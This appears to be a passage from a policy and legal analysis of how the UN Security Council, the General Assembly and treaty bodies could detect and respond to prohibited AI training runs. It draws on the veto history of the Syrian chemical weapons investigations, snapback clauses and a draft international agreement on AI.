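A government would not announce a secret training run, but its refusal to admit inspectors can be as public as a nuclear test, and the Council could agree in advance how to respond to a refusal. Suppose the country has five days to explain itself and gives a poor answer. The Council meets and, on day 10, orders a pause within 72 hours. The country refuses on day 13, and the Council imposes sanctions on day 18, as quickly as it did with North Korea. If states need fifteen days to implement them, as they did with Libya, the sanctions take effect on day 33. Fifty-seven days would remain, but only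 if no permanent member objected at any stage.

### How sure the Council should be

Because the Charter sets no standard of proof, the members have to choose their own. Their choice might depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that stopping a lawful run does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a prohibited one does 9. Let *p* be the probability that the run is prohibited.

The expected harm from error is (1 − *p*) × 1 if the Council acts and *p* × 9 if it does nothing. Acting is therefore better when 1 − *p* is less than 9*p*, that is, when *p* is more than 10%. In general, the threshold is the harm from wrongly acting divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from wrongly doing nothing.

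A reversible pause lowers the threshold because a mistake does less harm. If the harm from wrongly pausing is 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 9), or about 1%. This assumes that a pause always prevents the harm from a dangerous run. If it works only half the time, because the government may cheat or refuse, it prevents an average harm of 4.5 instead of 9, and the threshold rises to about 2%. Harsher measures have a higher threshold because a mistake does more harm. If mistaken sanctions would do as much harm as a missed run, the Council should want a probability above 50%.

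Real prices suggest a short pause would be fairly cheap. One estimate by Baker and colleagues puts the cost of renting an H100 at $2 an hour. At that price, leaving 20,000 H100s idle for a week would waste about $7 million. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that buying the chips would cost about $625 million. The calculation leaves out customers who lose a service and any secrets inspectors might learn, which could matter more to the operator than the rent.

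If the Council acted whenever the probability was exactly 10%, nine out of ten of its targets would be innocent. Rival governments could misuse such a low threshold, since it is much easier to make an accusation look 10% likely than to prove it. Council members would also disagree about the harms. A government that fears human extinction might rate the harm of missing a run in the millions, so almost any suspicion would be enough for it to act. One that thinks the danger is exaggerated might rate that harm below 1.

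Even an accurate test can lead people to overestimate the probability of a prohibited run. Suppose that one data centre in a thousand hides such a run and that inspectors test 100,000 centres with the five-minute method. They would correctly flag about 96 of the 100 centres with prohibited runs, but also about 1,000 without them. A flagged centre would therefore have only about a 9% chance of hiding a prohibited run. A full day of readings wrongly flags about one in a thousand centres without prohibited runs. With that method, the chance would be about 47%, even if every operator hiding a run used the best disguise. In the invented case, the missing chips would raise these probabilities, and permitted work with a similar rhythm would lower them.

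The calculation illustrates a choice and is not a rule of law. The Council can use it to decide when to act, but not what to believe. A 12% chance that the country is training a forbidden model might justify a week's pause, but it would not justify announcing that the country is doing so. Colin Powell made a similar mistake in 2003, when he presented uncertain intelligence about Iraq's weapons to the Council as fact.

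### A draft agreement with shorter deadlines

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Their draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its initial Executive Council, which would act by consensus.

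The draft would make the accusation easier to prove. Anyone holding more computing power than 16 H100s provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A building with 20,000 unregistered chips would break that rule whatever the chips were used for, so inspectors could establish the violation by counting them.

Disputes would also move quickly. Under Article XI of the draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this article, allows ten days for clarification. If the clarification is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection under Article X, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. Officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, which would make it harder to move the chips.

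In the hypothetical case, inspectors could enter the building about a week after the complaint. They would not need a Security Council resolution, because the country would have agreed to inspections when it joined. But the draft sets deadlines only for the accused state, with none for the Executive Council to order an inspection or rule on a violation.

If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues say the Executive Council could also take its recommendations to the Security Council, as the chemical weapons body can.

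Under Article XII, a party to the agreement may take protective action without waiting for any of this when there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The draft treats any unauthorised development above its computing limits as such an attempt. As with Iraq, this puts the burden on the suspected state, because it would be no defence that the developer only wanted a better translation tool.

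A state is supposed to take protective action only as a last resort, after steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be proportionate and end when the threat does, and the state must publicly explain the action's purpose and targets. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

### Objections to the draft

The most obvious legal problem is the use of force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many lawyers reject pre-emptive self-defence even against an army preparing to invade. Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that stating the conditions for force openly strengthens deterrence and limits abuse. This is a reasonable political argument, but it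 does not create legal authority to use force, especially against a country that never joined the treaty. The Security Council could authorise force under Article 42, so its approval would matter more than the draft suggests.

The exception for urgent cases is also too wide. The draft requires peaceful steps first only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a run with ninety days left is time-sensitive. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. The later review is meant to discourage abuse, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself if it had carried out the strike.

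The need for consensus could also delay the inspection. China or the United States could refuse to approve an inspection of a close partner, much as either could use its veto in the Security Council. Scher and colleagues accept this as a reflection of power, since no agreement would work without both countries. Their proposal also gives each of the two its own verification effort and full access to the coalition's information. If one refused, the other would probably still learn about the suspected run, but it would have to choose between accepting the refusal and acting alone.

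Scher and colleagues also raise the objection that their draft lets countries keep too many chips. A government that broke the agreement openly could start a large run at once, and with 20,000 chips it would pass the cap before the five-day deadline for an answer. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade to respond. Scher and colleagues chose instead to preserve existing uses of AI, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

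That optimism depends partly on technology that does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the great majority of the verification methods they examined needed years of development, but that physical access could often make up for this, because inspectors can count chips and install cameras without any new invention. In the suspected building, that would probably be enough to establish whether the missing chips were there, though it might not show what they had been computing.

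The draft's largest obstacle is that governments do not want it. Scher and colleagues admit this and propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency measures. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to accept the full agreement once they understand the risk. Leaders who think the chance is close to zero would see no reason to accept the agreement and would also have reason to worry about its surveillance of researchers, though Scher and colleagues believe that leaving superintelligence to a few people in one company would threaten freedom more.

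## How the veto limits the Council, and ways around it

In the invented case, sanctions could begin on day 18 only if no permanent member vetoed them. In Syria, the Council had a report from its own investigators on who had defied it, and it usually has no such report. Russia had voted to create the investigation, but it vetoed sanctions based on the results and then ended the investigation.

### A threat with no named culprit

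On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed that chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to say who used them. The United States threatened air strikes, but on 14 September it agreed with Russia that Syria would instead join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and give up its stockpile.

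The UN Security Council made the plan binding thirteen days later in *Resolution 2118* (2013), which determined that the use of chemical weapons in Syria threatened the peace, as would their use anywhere. Al-Jbori is therefore wrong, as far as chemical weapons are concerned, to write that the Council never agreed that Syria met the Article 39 threshold. The Council did not say who had used the weapons, so Russia could vote for the resolution while blaming the rebels for Ghouta.

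The Council also decided that if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again, it would "impose measures under Chapter VII". But the Council did not choose the measures or say who would declare a breach. Sanctions would still need another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

### Findings with a stated standard of proof

New attacks followed in 2014, many of them with chlorine. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, could confirm an attack but not assign blame. On 7 August 2015 the Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. The vote was unanimous, and members repeated the promise of Chapter VII measures, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015).

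The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism had no judicial powers and could not compel anyone to testify. Its *First report* (2016) set out three grades of evidence: "overwhelming" (highly convincing), "substantial" (very solid) and "sufficient" (credible and reliable enough to support a finding). The definition of "sufficient" is almost circular, but Council members could see from it that a finding might rest on evidence well short of certainty.

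SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, lists six attacks for which the Mechanism named a culprit. The "non-state actor" in the list was Islamic State (ISIL).

| Place | Date | Chemical | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
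| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulphur mustard | ISIL |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Sulphur mustard | ISIL |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

In their third report, the investigators reached a conclusion about who was responsible in three cases but found the evidence insufficient in three others (United Nations, 2016).

Their most important case was Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town where sarin killed dozens of people. In its *Seventh report* (2017), the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism considered eight scenarios and concentrated on two, a bomb dropped from an aircraft and an explosive device on the ground. Experts thought a heavy, fast-moving object had made the crater. A device on the ground would have done more damage nearby, and no witness had seen anyone plant one. Authentic videos showed four plumes over the town between 6:42 and 6:52 on the morning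 of the attack, and the investigators placed a Syrian aircraft close by at about that time.

A laboratory study then connected the sarin to the government. It found that one ingredient had most likely come from Syria's original stockpile, which Syria was supposed to have given up. The government also contradicted itself. It had publicly said that its air force bombed the town with conventional weapons around midday, but an air force representative told the investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

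The investigation had weaknesses. Nobody from the Mechanism went to Khan Shaykhun, because a terrorist group controlled the town and someone had filled the crater with concrete. Investigators visited the airbase at Sha'irat but took no samples, since they saw little chance of finding traces of a single bomb on such a large site. They could not completely rule out a device on the ground. They said they were "confident" that Syria was responsible, but described their evidence only as "sufficient".

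### The vetoes of 2017

On 28 February 2017, before the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the Council voted on a draft from France, Britain and the United States that would have imposed sanctions on 21 Syrian people, companies and organisations because of the earlier chlorine findings. The United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution* records nine votes in favour, the minimum needed, three against (Russia, China and Bolivia) and three abstentions.

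Some objections were about evidence. Ethiopia abstained because the investigators had found only "sufficient information". Egypt and Bolivia pointed out that the Mechanism had not accused the people and companies on the list. This was a good objection, because evidence that a government dropped chlorine does not show which firms helped it. China said it was too early to reach a conclusion, and Russia complained of "suspicious sources" and a plan for regime change.

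The Mechanism's mandate was due to end in November. Russia vetoed its renewal on 24 October, although eleven members voted for it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The report on Khan Shaykhun came out two days later. On 16 November Russia vetoed another renewal, again with eleven votes in favour. Russia's own draft would have extended the investigation, but it also cast doubt on the existing findings and asked for teams to go to Khan Shaykhun and the airbase. It received four votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. Japan proposed a 30-day extension the next day, and Russia vetoed that too.

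Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, compared the situation to the American case against Iraq in 2003. The comparison was a fair warning, but it described the evidence poorly. In 2003 the United States presented its own intelligence, whereas this accusation came from a UN-backed body that Russia had helped create and that had also blamed ISIL.

### Whether better proof would have helped

Weak evidence does not seem to have been Russia's real objection, because its position hardened even after the Khan Shaykhun report provided physical evidence much stronger than disputed witness accounts. Russia also cast its October veto before it could have read the report. In April 2018 it vetoed a proposal for a new investigative body, and Nebenzia asked why anyone needed an investigation if the guilty party had already been chosen, according to Rudaw's *UN Security Council fails to pass resolution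 on Syria chemical weapons*.

The test is imperfect because some of Russia's complaints about method were reasonable. China and Egypt also wanted site visits, and Russia offered a way to continue the work. No one can know how Russia would have voted if investigators had reached the crater at once and collected their own samples. But Russia's alternative would have required the other members to question findings they accepted, and by then Russia had much to lose from investigators who kept blaming its ally.

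Evidence may have had more influence on members without a veto. Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained on sanctions in February but voted to renew the Mechanism in November. Renewing an investigation is easier to support than sanctions, so their votes do not prove that the new report persuaded them. But better evidence can help an accuser reach the nine votes a resolution needs. In Syria's case, it did not stop Russia from using its veto, even though Russian officials may have privately believed the evidence.

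Like Russia, the United States has used its veto to protect its friends. The American scholar Stephen Zunes counted at least 42 American vetoes of resolutions about Israel that would otherwise have passed unanimously, according to Global Issues' *Russian & US Vetoes Protect Client States* (2017).

### Attribution outside the Council

In June 2018 the member states of the OPCW, where no state has a veto, voted by a two-thirds majority to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The team it set up to do this found in its first report that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. By 2024 the team had issued three more reports, blaming Syrian government forces in two and ISIL in one.

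The OPCW's fifth report (2026) concerns a chlorine cylinder that fell near a hospital in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it, injuring 35 people named in the report. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and tested whether someone might have staged the scene. It does not make final findings of non-compliance or criminal guilt.

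Investigators had full access to Syria for the first time for this report, because Bashar al-Assad had fled in December 2024 and the new authorities cooperated. They found nothing concrete to support the old government's position. The new authorities have a motive to blame the old government, but the OPCW had kept the cylinder since April 2017, and its experts could examine the corrosion and damage for themselves.

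The OPCW could also impose its own penalty. In April 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Russia and China voted against the suspension but could not block it. It was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had taken the required steps, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that Syria regained its vote in July 2026 after what the OPCW called a "change in circumstances".

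That month's decision did not mean the old suspicions were wrong. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The OPCW had been able to keep investigating Syria and to punish it as a member, but it could not order other countries to stop trading with Syria.

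### Where the computing power is

The veto would be a bigger problem with AI, because the United States and China, both permanent members, are among the states most able to carry out a dangerous training run. A 2025 survey by Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. The survey covered only a fraction of all clusters and used data up to March 2025, so these shares are approximate and may have changed.

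On those figures, nine-tenths of the capacity is in two countries that can veto a finding against themselves. Neither would have to abstain, because the decision would be made under Chapter VII. Either could also use its veto to protect a company based on its territory or an ally that hosts the company's data centres. If a Chinese company rented American chips in Malaysia, China could veto sanctions on Malaysia, while the United States could separately stop selling it chips.

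The remaining tenth is still large. If it held a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips, it would have 2 million, enough for about a hundred data centres like the one in the invented case. The Council might act against some of these, but many are in countries close to Washington or Beijing. A middle-sized state with no protector is the easiest to sanction, but it is also one of the less likely places for the most advanced training run.

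Commercial interests make the veto more likely, because a government that will not restrict its companies at home is unlikely to let the Council restrict them. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. He argues that governments outside the European Union have hesitated to regulate AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage. He also sees a "catastrophic mismatch" between those with the power to govern AI and those with an interest in doing so.

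The United States rejected international controls at the Council's September 2026 meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China was more open to shared rules, but that does not commit it to accepting sanctions on a Chinese company.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have made more progress in direct talks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Either government could use such a channel to ask about a suspicious event before making a public accusation, without needing a Council vote.

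Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* in December. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's November report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

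An unwritten promise is hard to enforce because each side can later describe it differently. Even if both leaders meant the same thing, a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions covers how AI is used and would not limit a company's training run. None of the reported commitments gives inspectors access to a data centre or restricts either country's veto.

The talks still matter. The Council could adopt Resolution 2118 because the United States and Russia had already agreed on a plan for Syria's weapons, which the resolution made binding on all states. A written agreement between the United States and China on training limits could reach the Council in the same way. The hard part would be agreeing in advance on what happens if either country, or one of its allies, breaks it.

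### Sanctions that one member can preserve

The veto can also keep sanctions in place after the reason for them has gone. Ending open-ended sanctions, such as those imposed on Libya and Iraq, takes a new decision that any permanent member can veto. The American lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993, and Sedehi later used the phrase for the vote on Iran's snapback.

The sanctions on Iraq show how a veto can prolong a mistake. The Council had tied the end of the oil embargo to disarmament, but in March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile years earlier. Even if inspectors had been able to prove that, the United States could have used its veto to keep the sanctions for a purpose the Council had never adopted.

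A sanction with a time limit ends unless the Council votes to renew it, so a permanent member cannot use its veto to keep it in place. In May 2000 the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which expired because the Council did not renew it.

The weakness of requiring renewal is that a permanent member friendly to the accused can veto it even if the accusation is right. Russia did this for Mali in August 2023. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to extend sanctions on people obstructing the country's peace agreement, but Russia vetoed the extension and the sanctions ended.

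| How the Council designs the measure | What happens if it cannot agree |
|---|---|
| New sanctions | They never start. |
| Sanctions with no end date | They continue. |
| Sanctions with a time limit | They end on the set date. |
| Snapback | The old sanctions return. |
| Sanctions that end on an inspectors' report | They end if inspectors report compliance. |

A short time limit on a pause in a suspected training run would be safest if it began when inspectors entered the building. Two weeks from their arrival would leave time to count the chips and analyse the power readings, and the pause would then end unless the Council renewed it. If the limit began on the day of the resolution, a government could keep inspectors out until it expired.

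Sanctions on a state for refusing access to inspectors could last until the inspectors reported that they had been let in. The Council used a similar rule for Libya in 1998, when it decided in advance to suspend sanctions once the suspects arrived for trial. Such a rule prevents a hostile permanent member from using its veto to prolong sanctions on an innocent state, provided that the inspectors are independent and the required steps are clear.

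### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a treaty on atomic energy that would be enforced without any veto. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to a new UN commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

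Baruch also demanded that punishment for violations be certain. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. He wanted to remove the veto only in matters of atomic energy. An earlier American report, overseen by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, contained no such demand. It relied instead on a state's seizure of the authority's plants to warn other countries in time for them to respond.

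The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls later. It refused to give up its veto because most UN members then sided with the United States and might have voted to punish it. The commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Negotiations continued until 1948 without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

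The veto was only one reason the plan failed. It would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period, and Stalin was already trying to build his own. He might have rejected the plan even with the veto intact. Acheson thought the demand to give up the veto added little, because punishing the Soviet Union would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

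There was more room for agreement on inspection. In late 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, indicated that the veto need not apply to the daily work of an inspection body, though it would still apply in the Council. An AI agreement could make the same division by letting inspectors enter a site on a majority vote and requiring a more demanding procedure for punishment.

The permanent members could lawfully do what Baruch wanted by amending the Charter, which requires all five to ratify the change, or by promising in a treaty not to veto certain drafts. A promise would be simpler but less secure. If a member broke it and voted against a draft, the Council would probably still treat the draft as defeated. Other states could complain that the treaty had been broken, but there would be no sanctions.

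### A snapback clause for AI

Snapback avoids that problem because a permanent member gives up its power to block the sanctions when it votes for the original resolution. For Iran, the Council had earlier sanctions that could return. It has none on AI, so it would first have to adopt sanctions that would take effect only after a specified event.

In November 1993 the Security Council decided that new sanctions on Libya would begin on 1 December, without another vote, unless the Secretary-General reported that Libya had met the Council's demands. A resolution on AI could similarly ban sales of advanced chips and cloud services to any state that refused inspectors for more than five days, with the inspectorate reporting the refusal.

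A snapback clause would work better if an inspectorate could trigger it, rather than a single government. Any one participant could trigger the snapback of sanctions on Iran, which led to a predictable argument over who counted as a participant. A clause based on a refusal to give inspectors access would also be easier to check than one based on a prohibited run. But the inspectors would need a stated standard for demanding access, or a rival could use them to search commercial data centres for secrets.

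The obstacle is that the Council must first vote to adopt a snapback clause, and any permanent member can veto it. Russia and China accepted snapback for Iran because it applied to one other country and came with a deal they wanted. A clause covering every state would let sanctions fall on the United States or China without giving either a chance to veto them. Both are more likely to accept a version that exempts permanent members, which would be lawful but would leave out about nine-tenths of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's survey. Other states would have good reason to call the exemption unfair, as many already call the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

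The best time to agree on such a clause is before anyone knows who will be accused. All fifteen members voted to create the Syrian investigation in 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal two years later.

### Promises not to use the veto

After the Ghouta attack, France proposed that permanent members voluntarily stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and Mexico joined it in promoting the idea. A separate 2015 code of conduct asks all Council members not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 states have signed it, including France and Britain.

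These pledges are lawful because no member has to use its veto. They are easy to break because they create no legal duty. France and Britain have not cast a veto since 1989, so they give up little by making these promises. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the code.

The code would not cover a suspected training run unless the danger was already a mass atrocity. A new pledge could cover AI, perhaps with permanent members promising not to veto inspections even if they kept the right to veto sanctions. But France's original idea had an exception for a permanent member's vital national interests, and the United States and China would almost certainly claim that exception for their leading AI companies.

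### What the General Assembly can do

The General Assembly has no veto and can act when a veto blocks the Council. In November 1950, during the Korean War, it adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace at American urging. The resolution lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. Nine Council members can call the session in a procedural vote, or a majority of UN members can request it.

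The Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials against China and North Korea in May 1951, after finding that China had committed aggression in Korea. In 2022 it acted within five days of a veto. Russia vetoed a Council draft on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly over Russia's objection, and on 2 March the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw. That pace would be fast enough to act during a ninety-day training run.

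Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly could not force it to. The Assembly's recommendations do not bind states under Article 25 or override other treaties under Article 103. A government that had promised to sell chips to the suspect could not use a recommendation to justify stopping the sales, although it could use Council sanctions. It would need an exception in its trade agreement, such as a national security clause.

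Uniting for Peace mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a suspected training run would at most be a threat to the peace. Even after a breach or an act of aggression, an Assembly recommendation probably cannot legalize an attack that the Charter otherwise forbids. The Assembly could properly urge a pause, ask the state to admit inspectors and recommend that other states stop supplying it.

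The General Assembly can also collect evidence. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body that prepares case files on crimes in Syria, as HuffPost reported. The OPCW's investigators must now share their information with that body. Russia's later vetoes could end the Council's investigation but not the Assembly's. A similar Assembly body for AI could keep records of an incident, though it could not compel access to a data centre.

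Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the proposal, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The first debate, in June 2022, was about Russia and China's veto of new sanctions on North Korea.

The debate makes a permanent member defend its veto before the other UN members, but it cannot reverse the veto. Russia had already faced such a debate over North Korea when it vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts in 2024. The rule might have more effect on a government such as China's, which cares about its reputation in poorer countries, if those countries believed a veto had put them in danger.

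### Treaty bodies and coalitions

A treaty body can impose more on its members than the General Assembly can, because they have agreed to its rules. An AI agreement could allow a majority of members to order inspections, suspend a member's vote and cut it off from shared benefits such as imported chips. If the United States and China joined on those terms, neither could use its Council veto to block these measures. Either could still insist during negotiations that the treaty body decide by consensus, or leave the treaty later.

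A state that never joined would have no obligations to the treaty body. Members could still refuse to sell it chips or cloud services, because international law generally lets governments choose their trading partners unless they have promised otherwise. Such refusals would often hurt the state. The most advanced chips depend on American designs, Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so a few governments can restrict much of the supply without the Council. But China makes its own chips and could sell them to a state under embargo.

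Freezing a state's assets is legally riskier than refusing to sell to it. International law lets an injured state suspend some of its own duties towards the wrongdoer to make it comply, but lawyers disagree about whether uninjured states may do the same. In either case, the target must have broken a rule that binds it, and without a treaty, a country training a powerful model may not have done so.

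A coalition has no similar option for using force. After Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 missiles at the Sha'irat airbase, six months before the Council's investigators reported. In April 2018 it struck Syria again, with France and Britain, over an attack on the town of Douma. Britain claimed a right of humanitarian intervention that most states do not recognise. The OPCW's team concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for the Douma attack.

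The three governments had therefore identified the right culprit, but they had neither the Council's permission nor a convincing claim of self-defence. A coalition that bombed a data centre after a veto would face the same legal objection and might also destroy the evidence of what the chips had been used for.
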